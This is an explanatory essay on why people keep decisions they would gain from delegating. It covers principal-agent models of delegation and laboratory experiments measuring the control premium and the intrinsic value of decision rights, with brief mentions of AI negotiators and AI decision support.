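# The value people place on keeping decisions, and how much they will delegate to better-informed agents and AI negotiators

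## What does it mean to hand over a decision, and when does it pay?

To delegate a decision is to let someone else make it for you. Patients delegate to doctors, shareholders to managers and home sellers to estate agents. A newer option is an AI negotiator, a software system with authority to make or accept offers on a person's behalf. Economists have studied the theory of delegation since the 1970s, and experimenters have since found that people often keep decisions they would do better to hand over. To judge how large that reluctance is, we first need to know what someone who cared only about the outcome would do.

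Suppose a woman wants to sell a piano through a dealer who knows the buyer better than she does. She is the principal, the person who holds the decision and may keep it or hand it over. The dealer is the agent, the person or system she may hand it to. If she hands it over, she gives the dealer a decision right, which is the authority to make a given choice, in this case the price, and have it take effect.

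A decision right has instrumental value when its holder values the outcomes it lets her bring about. If an owner would set a better price than a dealer, keeping the right to set it earns her money. She may also value making the decision herself, even when this earns her nothing. The right's intrinsic value is whatever it is worth to her beyond its instrumental value. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) note in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that philosophers and psychologists have long argued that some decision rights have intrinsic value, and that this is part of the appeal of ideas such as autonomy and liberty.

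An observer can hope to measure the control premium, which is the expected money a person gives up to keep a decision, whatever her motive. Intrinsic value may be part of this premium, but nobody can observe it directly. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, treat the premium as a willingness to pay to control one's own payoff. A principal under-delegates if she hands over less authority than would maximise her expected payoff, and over-delegates if she hands over more. Using either term requires some way of working out the payoff-maximising amount.

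### The benchmark

The usual starting point is a small model in which people care only about outcomes. Possible prices for the piano are measured on a scale from 0 (£1,000) to 1 (£2,000). The right price, θ, depends on how keen the buyer is. The dealer knows θ exactly, while the owner knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Her loss from a wrong price is (price − θ)². If she asks too much, the buyer may walk away, and if she asks too little, she gives money away. Either way, doubling the error quadruples the loss. If a loss of 1 equals £1,000, a price that is £100 off (0.1 on the scale) costs her £10, and one that is £300 off costs her £90.

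The dealer's goals differ slightly from hers. He may want to sell the piano by Friday, and it will sell faster at a lower price. His preferred price is θ − b, where b is the agent's bias, the distance between what he would choose and what she would want if she knew as much as he does.

If the owner decides alone, her best asking price is the middle of the range, £1,500. Her average loss is then the variance of θ, which for a uniform distribution on [0,1] is 1/12, or about 0.083. This is equivalent to £83. If she hands the price over completely, the dealer's price misses her ideal by b whoever the buyer is, so she always loses b². Delegation therefore gives her a smaller average loss when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.289.

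Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, write the principal's net gain from delegating as the variance of θ minus b², multiplied by a weight for how much the decision matters to her. Their agent leans too high and the dealer leans too low, but a squared loss treats the two alike. This formula also applies beyond the uniform case, and it implies that the principal gains from delegating when the agent's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what she doesn't know. So the less the owner knows about piano buyers, the more bias she should accept from the dealer.

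Suppose that b is 0.1. The dealer prices the piano £100 too low, which costs her £10, whereas deciding alone would cost her £83. Handing over the decision therefore saves her £73 on average. If she keeps it anyway, she under-delegates, and her control premium is at least £73, the amount she gave up.

Now let b be 0.4. The dealer underprices by £400, which costs the owner £160. She should keep the decision. If she hands it over, she over-delegates and is £77 worse off than if she had kept it. Foerster and Habermacher extend this case by letting the agent pay for the decision right. A dealer who cares about the price as much as the owner does would gain £243 from setting it himself, so he could pay her the £77 she loses and still gain. An owner who cared only about outcomes would accept anything above £77, so one who held out for £150 would need some other reason.

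These are averages, and in some sales the owner would have set a better price herself. Even with a bias of 0.1, her £1,500 would have been closer to the right price than the dealer's figure whenever the right price fell within £100 of £1,500, which happens in one sale out of five. At the break-even bias of 0.289, she would have been closer in about 58 per cent of sales. The benefit of delegation is that it avoids large errors, so an owner who only counted the sales she could have priced better would take the decision back too early.

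### Limits, sign-off and advice

Real principals seldom have to choose between delegating everything and delegating nothing. They grant discretion, meaning a range of actions that the agent may take without asking. The economist Bengt Holmström put the problem in general form in work from 1977 and 1984. In his model, the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks the one he likes best. Since the dealer errs only towards too low a price, the obvious limit for him is a minimum price. But a minimum also loses sales to buyers who really won't pay that much.

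Scholars differ on who deserves credit for the solution. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, say that Holmström proved that a best set exists without working out what it looks like, and that Melumad and Shibano solved the uniform case in 1991. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, credit Holmström himself with the simple structure of the set. For the uniform case, it is undisputed that the principal need only rule out decisions beyond a single bound, which she tightens as the bias grows, and that some discretion remains worth granting until b reaches 0.5. Unlimited delegation stops being worthwhile much earlier, at 0.289, so an owner who refuses to give a dealer a free hand might sensibly let the same dealer decide within limits.

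A principal is sometimes better off with a less expert agent. Anesi and Seidmann show that when the agent's bias is moderate, the principal can do better with an agent who cannot tell certain situations apart than with a full expert who has the same bias.

All this assumes that the owner will stick to the limits she sets, but she might instead keep final approval of every price. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. An owner who knows nothing about the buyers can insist on approving each deal, but she will approve whatever the dealer proposes for fear of picking something worse, so the dealer has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

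In their model, both sides start out uninformed and have to spend effort to learn which of several projects is any good. An uninformed principal would rather do nothing than choose blindly. Suppose the best buyer for the owner would bring her £100, and the dealer's favourite buyer would bring her £60 on average. The owner has a 30 per cent chance of learning enough to choose for herself, and the dealer has a 50 per cent chance.

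- If she keeps formal authority, she expects £30 from the cases in which she is informed and £21 from those in which only he is, £51 in all.
- If she hands it over and neither changes how hard they look, she expects £30 from the cases in which he is informed and £15 from those in which only she is, £45 in all.

The £6 loss comes entirely from the cases in which both know the buyers and she would have overruled him. But delegating also gives the dealer more reason to find things out, because nobody can overrule him. In this example, delegating is better for her once his chance of being informed rises above 70 per cent. This assumes that her own chance stays at 30 per cent, though Aghion and Tirole expect her to look less hard after she delegates. They conclude that a principal should keep the decisions on which she is already very well informed. They also expect her to delegate those that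 matter little to her and a good deal to the agent.

The split between the right to decide and actual control also matters for software, because a person who keeps final approval may still lose control of the decision. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that when companies use an AI system for decision support, the system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even though managers retain formal sign-off. Park infers this from the theory. The experiments measure how far such systems will change their recommendations, not who controls the decision.

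The owner could instead ask the dealer for the right price and set it herself, but he will shade his answer. If she took his figure as exact, he would name one £100 too low; if she then added £100 to whatever he said, he would go lower still. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague messages are credible in this situation. With a bias of 0.1, the dealer can credibly convey only whether the right price is above or below £1,700. The owner charges £1,850 if it is above and £1,350 if it is below. (At exactly £1,700 he would like £1,600, which is halfway between those two prices, so he gains nothing by lying.) Her average loss is £31, well below the £83 from deciding in ignorance but three times what she would lose by letting him decide.

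Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made the comparison general: a principal does better to delegate to an informed agent than to ask for his advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the piano example the average losses are these:

| Agent's bias b | Owner decides alone | Owner asks, then decides | Dealer decides |
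|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | £83 | £31 | £10 |
| 0.20 | £83 | £61 | £40 |
| 0.27 | £83 | £83 | £73 |
| 0.40 | £83 | £83 | £160 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message from the dealer is credible, so asking him is useless, but letting him decide is still worthwhile until the bias gets slightly larger. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent's choice, a common instinct when delegating, typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

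### What a refusal reveals

If the owner turns down the dealer with a bias of 0.1, she gives up £73. That figure is calculated from the model's true values, but she acts on what she believes, so it may not be the price she puts on being in charge.

She may refuse because she thinks the dealer is more biased than he is. If she believes his bias is 0.3 when it is 0.1, refusing is the correct choice given that belief. Or she may doubt that he knows much about the buyer. She would have to doubt this strongly, because a dealer with a bias of 0.1 is worth employing once he removes about 12 per cent of the variance she faces.

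She may overestimate her accuracy. Suppose she thinks her guesses have a standard error of £80, when the true figure is £289. She then expects to lose about £6 by deciding alone, less than the £10 the dealer would cost her.

The effect of disliking uncertainty depends on whether the owner knows the dealer's bias. If she does, his error is the same every time, whereas hers varies from nothing to £500, so risk aversion should push her towards handing over. (Dessein, in the 2000 version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, already listed the principal's risk aversion among the things on which the benefits of delegation depend.) Now suppose she doesn't know the bias, and the dealer is equally likely to be perfectly loyal or biased by 0.5. His average bias of 0.25 is comfortably low enough for handing over to be worthwhile if it were known, but his average cost to her is £125, because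 the cost rises with the square of the bias. She is right to refuse him even if she places no value on control itself. If she can't put odds on his loyalty, she may refuse because she dislikes betting on unknown odds.

A supervisor can also fail to delegate without mistrusting her subordinate. *Failure to Delegate and Loss of Control* (Mylovanov, 2004) offers a theory of micromanagement in which a supervisor gets thoroughly involved in a subordinate's work even though delegating would be better. This inefficiency persists even when the two want the same thing and delegation costs almost nothing.

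We therefore can't learn much about why people refuse to delegate from how often they refuse. Owens and colleagues partly addressed this by eliciting participants' beliefs separately and comparing each choice with the one that would maximize expected money given those beliefs. If people report their beliefs accurately, this comparison accounts for doubt about the other person and overconfidence in oneself. Dislike of uncertainty is harder to account for, since a person can estimate the average payoff correctly and still dislike the variation around it.

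## Do people keep authority when giving it up would earn them more?

Three laboratory experiments with very different tasks suggest that people often keep authority even when giving it up would earn them more. Participants searched for a valuable card in one, bet on a quiz in another and chose between coloured shapes in the third. The experimenters allowed for mistaken beliefs by asking participants how they rated their own chances or the other player's.

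### The authority game

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. The 504 players, including those in follow-up sessions, were mostly students in Zurich. Half were principals and half agents. Players in the main experiment played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner.

The players see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, a red one is best for the principal, a blue one is best for the agent, and the other 33 pay nothing. A blind pick is worth only about 2 points, so a player who knows nothing should take the 10. Each round has six steps:

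1. The principal starts with the right to pick the card. She keeps it or gives it to the agent, and she can't take it back during the round.
2. Both players choose how hard to search. Effort runs from 0 to 100 and equals the percentage chance of seeing what is on every card. The cost rises with the square of effort: a 5 per cent chance costs 0.06 points, a 50 per cent chance costs 6.25, and certainty costs 25.
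3. Both say how hard they expect the other to search.
4. The agent learns who holds the right, and each player finds out privately whether his or her own search succeeded.
5. The player without the right recommends a card.
6. The player with the right picks a card, which determines what both of them earn.

A recommendation therefore matters only when the player in control hasn't seen the cards. Players' choices at this stage were close to the theoretical prediction. Those in control almost always picked their own favourite if they had seen the cards, and followed the recommendation about 95 per cent of the time if they had not.

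Each player's favourite card paid that player 40 points. Fehr and colleagues varied the conflict of interest by having that card pay the other player either 20 or 35 points. The table gives the principal's expected earnings if both players search as much as the model predicts.

| Agent's favourite pays principal | Principal's favourite pays agent | Principal expects if she keeps the right | Principal expects if she delegates | Payoff-maximising delegation rate | Actual rate |
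|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 0% | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 20.1 | 17.3 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 100% | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 100% | 42.7% |

The bottom row is the clearest case for delegating. In the model, a principal who keeps the right searches with effort 45 and the agent with effort 35. She finds her red card, worth 30 points more to her than the face-up card, 45 per cent of the time. In another 19 per cent of rounds only the agent finds anything, and his blue card is worth 25 points more to her than the face-up card. After adding the basic 10 points and subtracting 5.1 for her search, she expects 23.3 points.

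If she delegates, the agent raises his effort to 55 and she cuts hers to 25. She gets the blue card 55 per cent of the time and her own red card 11 per cent of the time, and she spends only 1.6 points on searching. Her expected earnings rise to 25.6 because she gives up a few chances at 40 points for many more at 35, and the agent does most of the searching.

Yet principals who should have delegated every time did so in only about four rounds out of ten. They did respond to the incentives, delegating in only about one round in seven when it didn't pay. But even in the bottom-row version, 40 per cent of principals never delegated.

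In that version, principals who kept the right to decide earned 18.4 points on average, while those who gave it up earned 26.6, about 45 per cent more. Agents also earned more under delegation, 18.1 points compared with 15.9.

Principals who delegated may have differed from the others in other ways, so Fehr and colleagues also used what each principal who kept the right said she expected of the agent to calculate how much she could have expected to earn by delegating and then searching as much as was worthwhile. By her own beliefs, she would have done better to delegate in 92 per cent of these cases in the bottom-row version, and in 68 per cent when each favourite paid the other player 35. Delegating would still have been better in 75 and 47 per cent of cases if she had then not searched at all. So expecting the agent to be lazy doesn't explain why most of these principals kept the right.

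People often kept authority even after more practice. Fehr and colleagues ran a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, and principals still delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time in the last 25 rounds. By then most principals had settled into a habit. The half who delegated less did so in 11 per cent of those rounds, and the other half in nearly 88 per cent.

### Effort and regret

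In the bottom-row version, whoever held the right to decide also searched harder than the model predicts, and the other party searched less. When principals kept the right, their effort averaged 58 (predicted 45) and their agents' averaged 17 (predicted 35). When agents had the right, their effort averaged 65 (predicted 55) and the principals' averaged 21 (predicted 25).

The players in control searched harder than made sense, even given what they expected of their partners. Subordinates' low effort is harder to interpret. They expected the other player to search hard, which made their own searching less useful, and their average effort was close to the best response to that belief. But between 28 and 54 per cent of their choices, depending on the version and the role, were for zero effort, although a 5 per cent chance of finding the cards cost almost nothing.

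Fehr and colleagues tested whether agents put in less effort out of resentment when principals kept the right to decide. They had a computer assign the right by a virtual coin flip, so that agents had no one to resent or thank. The agents' effort was statistically indistinguishable from their effort when principals chose whether to keep the right.

Fehr and colleagues think regret explains much of the pattern. Suppose the principal delegates and the agent picks the blue card, which pays the principal 35. If her own search failed, she has little to regret. If it succeeded, she can see the red card that would have paid her 40, and knows she could have had it by keeping the right to decide. She earns 35 either way, so someone who cared only about money wouldn't mind whether her search had succeeded.

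The principals did mind being overruled. After delegating, a principal was about 21 percentage points more likely to delegate again if only the agent had found the cards than if neither had. This increase disappeared if both had found them and the agent had overruled her. On a seven-point scale, a group of principals rated getting the agent's card 5.97 on average when they hadn't seen the others, and 4.59 when the agent had overruled them.

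Fehr and colleagues then made overruling impossible by barring the player without the right to decide from searching or recommending. The delegation rate was 67 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in a game where agents could overrule principals, even though delegating paid better in that game. The difference is big, but it comes from only 14 principals in one game and 16 in the other. Principals still kept authority in a third of decisions when nobody could be overruled.

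In the online appendix to *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr and colleagues formally model three sources of regret. Players feel loser regret when they fail to find the cards and a bit more searching would have paid off, which pushes players in control to search too hard. They feel overrule regret when they have searched in vain because the other player was in control and informed. This regret is worse for a player who had found a better card, and it grows with the difference between the two cards. A player who expects to feel it will search less as a subordinate or try not to become one. Delegation regret is the principal's regret about the choice to delegate.

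Overrule regret can't be the whole explanation, because a principal can avoid it completely by delegating and not searching. In the bottom-row version, three quarters of the decisions to keep the right came from principals who would have expected to earn more by doing that. If regret explains these cases, it must be delegation regret. Players could feel delegation regret in this game because the computer showed each of them the random number that decided whether her search succeeded. A principal who hadn't searched could still work out that she would have found the red card if she had kept the right and searched.

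Individual differences also provide some evidence. Participants could accept or refuse a series of coin-flip gambles in which they stood to win 6 Swiss francs or lose between 2 and 7. Each additional refusal went with a 12 per cent lower likelihood of delegating when delegation paid. Fehr and colleagues treat refusals as a rough measure of regret aversion, but people also refuse such gambles because they dislike losses or risk. Still, ordinary caution ought to favour delegating here. With the efforts the model predicts, the principal is about as likely to end up with only the face-up card if she keeps the right (36 per cent) as if she delegates (34 per cent), and in that case delegating leaves her with more because she has spent less on searching.

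The experiment can't rule out that principals disliked not knowing what the agent would do. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. A principal who kept the right relied mainly on her own effort, which she chose, while one who delegated relied on a stranger's. If she said she expected the agent to search with effort 55, she may have been confident of that figure or guessing, and Fehr and colleagues didn't ask which.

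However, doubt about the agent's effort would justify keeping the right only if the principal gave heavy weight to the possibility that the agent would make very little effort. In the bottom-row version, a principal who delegates and doesn't search earns 10 points plus 25 times the agent's chance of success. She matches the 18.4 points that principals earned by keeping the right as long as the agent's effort is at least 34, and agents in control averaged 65.

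The stated beliefs have weaknesses too. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and principals stated their beliefs after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have adjusted them to fit that decision. Principals also began every round with the right to decide, and some may have kept it simply because they already had it.

### Betting on yourself or on someone else

Owens and colleagues used a simpler task with no conflict of interest. Participants chose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and a bet that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. Given their stated beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions if they had wanted only to maximise their expected money. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to bet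 on themselves.

The 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium* reports an experiment by Owens and colleagues with 108 people, largely students at the University of Delaware. In the main conditions, each participant saw ten logic questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer correctly. She then chose one bet from each of ten pairs, with each bet worth $20 if it paid off. For each pair, the screen showed only her two earlier estimates, not the questions. Everyone took the quiz afterward.

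Suppose a participant thinks she has a 55 per cent chance of answering her question correctly and her partner has a 65 per cent chance of answering his. By these estimates, betting on herself is worth $11 and betting on her partner is worth $13, so if she bets on herself, she knowingly gives up $2 in expected winnings.

Now suppose that she is overconfident and her real chance is 40 per cent. Her bet is then worth only $8, which is $5 less than a bet on her partner. An observer who knew only the true odds might conclude that she was willing to pay $5 for control. But we know from her stated beliefs that $3 of this came from overrating herself. Overconfidence can't explain the other $2, which she would be giving up even if her beliefs were correct.

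Owens and colleagues gave participants a reason to state their beliefs honestly. For some participants, the computer selected one question and drew a random percentage. If the participant's estimate was higher than the number drawn, she was paid according to whether the answer to that question was right; otherwise she got a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning. Someone who believed the chance was 55 per cent but reported 70 would, if the computer drew 60, be left with a bet she considered worse than the ticket. Participants also gave their estimates before they knew they would be choosing between bets, so they had no reason to adjust their estimates to fit their choices. Since every bet paid either $20 or nothing, participants should have picked whichever they thought more likely to pay, whatever their attitude to risk.

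A participant who likes betting on herself may also prefer such a bet to a lottery ticket. She would then exaggerate her chances to get the bet, and Owens and colleagues would count part of her taste for control as overconfidence. They therefore regard their estimate of that taste as a lower bound.

The working paper's headline figures differ from those in the published version. In the three conditions in which participants stated their beliefs before choosing, they bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 56.3 per cent that their beliefs implied. Because computers paired the questions at random, people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excess over 50 per cent, and the preference for control for about one third.

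In the working paper, 64.9 per cent is the rate in a fourth condition, whose 22 participants gave no estimates and chose while looking at the two questions. The match suggests that the published comparison sets one group's choices against another group's beliefs. There is a case for this, since Owens and colleagues argue that people hesitate to make an obviously losing choice when their own percentages are on the screen. But people looking at the questions may also feel surer of their answers than they would have said beforehand, which would bring overconfidence back into the comparison. The gap within a single group is smaller, at about three and a half points, but it is a cleaner measure because it compares the choices and beliefs of the same people.

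The gap was wider when the choice was close. When participants' two estimates were within ten percentage points, they bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 53.8 per cent their estimates implied. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, almost everyone chose the bet they considered more likely to win. So people seem to give up expected earnings to keep control when the loss is small.

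Only 26 of the 83 participants who had a chance to give up expected money by betting on themselves ever did so. Owens and colleagues estimated how much worse the odds of betting on themselves had to be before each person bet on their partner instead. A cautious estimate, which assumes that anyone who always took the likelier bet placed no value on control, puts the average premium at $0.62 a bet. This came mostly from 18 people who were willing to give up about $3 each, while another six would pay to avoid betting on themselves. A more generous estimate puts the average at $1.19. The average bet was worth about $8, so the two estimates give the range of 8 to 15 per cent.

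Owens and colleagues also tested whether ambiguity affected participants' choices. A participant may trust an estimate of 60 per cent for her own chances of success but see the same figure for a stranger as a guess. The researchers therefore showed some participants how likely the partner thought he was to succeed. They showed others this estimate along with his score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered his question correctly.

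If ambiguity were driving the choices, information about the partner should have reduced the premium. In the pooled data, the gap between actual and implied bets on oneself did shrink, from 4.4 percentage points with no information to 0.4 with the most. But the average premium per person rose from $0.82 to $1.55 on the generous reading. The pooled gap shrank partly because a few people in the best-informed group kept betting on their partners against their own stated odds, one of them six times. Owens and colleagues conclude that the premium is distinct from ambiguity aversion. With about 30 people in each group and two measures that moved in opposite directions, I don't think the question is settled.

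It's also debatable whether anyone in this experiment delegated. Participants and partners took the same quizzes whichever bets they had chosen, and no one made a decision for anyone else. The participants paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance, and some may have done so because having money at stake made the quiz more exciting.

### Hindsight

One possible source of overconfidence is hindsight bias, the tendency to falsely remember having expected an outcome once you know it. *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally* (Danz, Kübler and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple model to show that this bias can lead to inefficient delegation.

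For example, a manager might give a new product a 50 per cent chance of success and, after it succeeds, remember having said 80 per cent. After a few such cases, she thinks she is a good forecaster and sees little point in leaving the next decision to someone who knows the market better, so she would keep it even if she disliked making such decisions.

Danz and colleagues tested their prediction online during the 2010 football World Cup. Participants forecast several outcomes and had to recall their forecasts once the results were known. The researchers measured each person's hindsight bias by the difference between the original and recalled forecasts. Participants with the bias more often failed to delegate optimally than those without it.

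This is a comparison between people, and those who misremember their forecasts may also differ in other ways that affect how they delegate. It also doesn't show whether hindsight-biased people found the other party's behaviour harder to predict, so ambiguity could still be involved. Hindsight bias is strongest as a rival explanation for the control premium where researchers see only that people refused to delegate. It explains the quiz experiment less well, because a participant who remembers her past judgments as better than they were should also give herself a high percentage, and Owens and colleagues would then count the result as overconfidence.

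### Choosing between shapes

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) told participants how good the agent was, which removed most of the uncertainty about it. Participants knew the agent was a computer algorithm.

The researchers recruited 54 people through a University College London website and analysed the 50 who finished. Participants saw pairs of coloured shapes and tried to pick the better one. In one block of trials, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one earned nothing. In the other, the right shape earned nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The researchers told participants to look for any rules that made some shapes better, but there were none, and everyone was right exactly half the time.

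After 120 practice trials, participants did another 120 in which they could let an adviser choose. Each trial had a new adviser, and the screen showed his success rate and fee. On a trial with £10 to gain, an adviser who was right 80 per cent of the time and charged £1 would earn the participant £7 on average, compared with £5 if she chose for herself. Delegating had the higher expected earnings on half the trials, so someone who cared only about money would have delegated 50 per cent of the time.

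Participants delegated on about 29 per cent of trials, whether they stood to gain or to lose. They kept the decision nearly half the time when delegating was worth more (47 per cent for gains and 48 per cent for losses), but delegated only about 5 per cent of the time when it was worth less. Carelessness alone should have made the two mistakes about equally common. The mistakes cost roughly £0.70 a trial.

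It is unclear whether participants paid the adviser's fee when the adviser chose wrongly. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that participants paid only if the adviser chose correctly, but their worked example subtracts the whole fee regardless. If participants paid only for correct choices, the benchmark slightly understates the advisers' value, and people under-delegated by more than the figures show.

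An earlier draft, *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), reports two smaller experiments, with 26 and 25 people, in which the researchers described the advisers as previous participants. The delegation rates were similar, at about 30 and 25 per cent, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to be the main reason for the 2017 result.

The draft also gives the control premium in pounds. In the experiment with 26 people, the average participant was equally likely to accept or reject an adviser worth £7.53, although choosing for oneself was worth only £5. The premium was therefore £2.53 for gains, and £2.85 for losses. These figures are larger than the loss per trial because they describe the point at which a person would switch, while many of the advisers on offer were so good or so bad that the choice was easy.

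Overconfidence had little to do with it. At the end, those 26 participants estimated that they had picked the right shape 49.9 per cent of the time on average. The other group was a little overconfident, with an average estimate of 57.8 per cent. Adjusting for this reduced their premium from £4.00 to £3.22 for gains and from £3.45 to £2.67 for losses.

These estimates are averages over the whole task, which is a weakness. A participant could believe she was right half the time overall and still have a strong hunch about a particular pair. In the 2017 experiment, participants saw the shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so they could have kept the pairs they felt sure about. But the 26 people in the first of the earlier experiments had to decide before seeing the shapes, and they under-delegated too.

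Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also claim that participants knew they were giving up money. They base this on the second of the earlier experiments, in which the 25 participants estimated how accurately they had delegated. These estimates did not differ significantly from their actual accuracy, which was about 70 per cent of trials with the better choice made. People who delegated better also tended to rate themselves higher, though for gains the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

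I find this suggestive at best. With 25 people, quite a large error in the average estimate could go undetected. Someone who realises she got about three trials in ten wrong may not know which ones, or that nearly all her mistakes were refusals to delegate. Better evidence would come from asking people, as they turn down a good adviser, which option they think will earn them more.

The kind of regret that Fehr and colleagues describe also fits this task poorly. Participants didn't learn the outcomes in the delegation stage, so they never found out when an adviser had picked the wrong shape and they themselves would have picked the right one. Risk aversion doesn't explain much either. The researchers estimated each person's attitudes to risk and to losses from a separate gambling task, and neither predicted how often people delegated.

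Ambiguity about the agent should have been less of a problem here than in the other experiments. The screen showed the adviser's success rate, while participants' own chances depended on rules that they hadn't found and that might not exist. People who disliked unknown odds should therefore have delegated more. But the experiment can't rule out that participants didn't believe the success rate. Those who suspected that a rate of 80 per cent was invented would have seen no loss in choosing for themselves. In the 2016 experiments they would have had some grounds for suspicion, since the human advisers did not exist.

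## Is control valued for itself, apart from what it earns?

To interpret the experiments so far, the researchers needed to know what participants believed about their own chances and the other party's. Bartling and colleagues found a way to measure the value of a decision right without knowing what the principal expects of the agent.

Each principal first stated how much effort an agent would have to make before she would hand over a decision. Her answer produced two gambles, one for keeping the decision and one for handing it over, that she considered equally good. She then stated how much money each gamble was worth to her when there was no decision to keep or hand over. If she had cared only about the outcomes, she should have given both the same price.

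### The delegation game

The principal and the agent can carry out one of two projects. The principal usually earns more from one and the agent from the other. Whoever holds the decision right picks the project and chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that person pays for the effort. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment and lists the payoffs for all ten versions of the game.

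In game 1, the principal's project pays her 220 points and the agent 190 if it succeeds. The agent's project pays him 220 and her 190. If either project fails, both players get 100. Effort costs its square divided by 100, so an effort of 60 costs 36 points. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent commits to a project and an effort in case he gets the decision right. The principal doesn't see what he chose.
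2. The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let him decide.
3. She chooses a project and an effort of her own in case she keeps the right.
4. If the agent's effort is at least as high as she demanded, his choices take effect. Otherwise hers do.
5. Whoever ends up with the right rolls two dice to see whether the project succeeds.

Suppose the principal cares only about her expected points. If she keeps the right to decide, she gets 100 points plus a chance of 120 more, minus the cost of her effort. Each extra point of effort adds 1.2 expected points but costs more than the last. Her best choice is an effort of 60, which gives her 100 + 72 − 36 = 136 expected points.

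If she delegates, the agent pays for the effort. Assuming he picks his own project, she expects 100 points plus 0.9 for each point of his effort, or 136 points if his effort is 40. She should therefore demand an effort of 40.

Demanding more effort can't make him work harder, because he has already committed to an effort level. Suppose she demands 60 and his effort is 50. She keeps the decision right and expects 136 points, although she could have expected 145 by delegating. If she demands 20 and his effort is 30, she delegates and expects 127 points, when she could have expected 136 by keeping the right. If his effort is 10 or 70, demanding 20, 40 or 60 leads to the same result. Demanding 40 is therefore best whether she thinks agents are diligent or lazy.

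A dislike of unknown odds should also matter little. The instructions told principals to ask themselves whether they would delegate if the agent had chosen an effort of 1, then 2, and so on until the answer was yes, and each effort level meant a known chance of success. In Fehr and colleagues' card game, by contrast, a principal who delegated had to guess how hard the agent would search.

She may still wonder which project the agent has picked. If she thought he might have generously picked hers, delegating would look better to her and she would demand less than 40. Bartling and colleagues assumed that he picked his own, so any such optimism would lead them to underestimate how much she values control.

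### Pricing the same gambles without the right

Suppose a principal chooses an effort of 60 for herself and also demands 60 from the agent. Later in the experiment, she faces two gambles based on these choices, with no project to choose and no decision to delegate. The control gamble gives her a 60 per cent chance of 184 points and a 40 per cent chance of 64, both after deducting the cost of her own effort. The delegation gamble gives her a 60 per cent chance of 190 points and a 40 per cent chance of 100.

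For each gamble, the principal states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. The computer then draws a random amount between the gamble's lowest and highest payoffs. She receives that amount if it is at least as high as the one she stated; otherwise, she plays the gamble. She can only lose by overstating or understating what the gamble is worth to her. Each gamble also pays another participant what the agent would have earned, so any concern the principal has for the other person's earnings applies equally in both parts.

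If this principal is risk-neutral, the payoffs alone make the control gamble worth 136 points to her and the delegation gamble worth 154. By demanding 60, she treated keeping control with the first gamble as equal to delegating with the second. Keeping the decision right must therefore have been worth 18 points to her, or about 13 per cent of the value of the control gamble.

In symbols, let V(keep) and V(delegate) be what she gets from keeping or delegating the decision apart from the payoffs, and let CE stand for a certainty equivalent. Her demand makes the two options equally good, so

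CE(control gamble) + V(keep) = CE(delegation gamble) + V(delegate).

Rearranging gives

V(keep) − V(delegate) = CE(delegation gamble) − CE(control gamble).

This difference is the intrinsic value of the decision right. It would be the same whether she enjoyed deciding or hated having someone else decide for her.

No attitude to risk could explain this principal's demand, because the two gambles have the same odds and the delegation gamble pays more whether the project succeeds or fails. If her demand were lower, her attitude to risk would matter, which is why Bartling and colleagues needed the prices she put on the gambles.

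The control gamble can leave her with as little as 64 points, while delegating never leaves her with less than 100, so a cautious person will discount the control gamble more. Economists often model mild caution by assuming that satisfaction grows with the square root of earnings. A principal with this level of caution would treat the control gamble as worth about 129 points and, if she had no taste for control, would demand an effort of only about 35. If she demanded 40 instead, she would treat the delegation gamble as worth about 133 points, which means she values control at about 4 points. A researcher who looked only at expected points would wrongly conclude that she placed no value on control.

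### What principals revealed

In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, 69 principals played the ten games. On average, they valued the delegation gambles 16.7 per cent more than the control gambles, and 83 per cent placed a positive value on the decision right. A risk-neutral principal who valued the decision right at 16.7 per cent would demand an effort of about 65 instead of 40 in game 1.

Comparing the gambles by their expected payoffs gives a smaller figure, 7.1 per cent, which corresponds to a demand of about 51 in game 1. This measure doesn't use the prices that principals stated, so errors in those prices can't affect it. But it is probably too low, because it ignores principals' caution. It is still the better measure for readers who distrust the pricing task, and it also shows principals paying for control.

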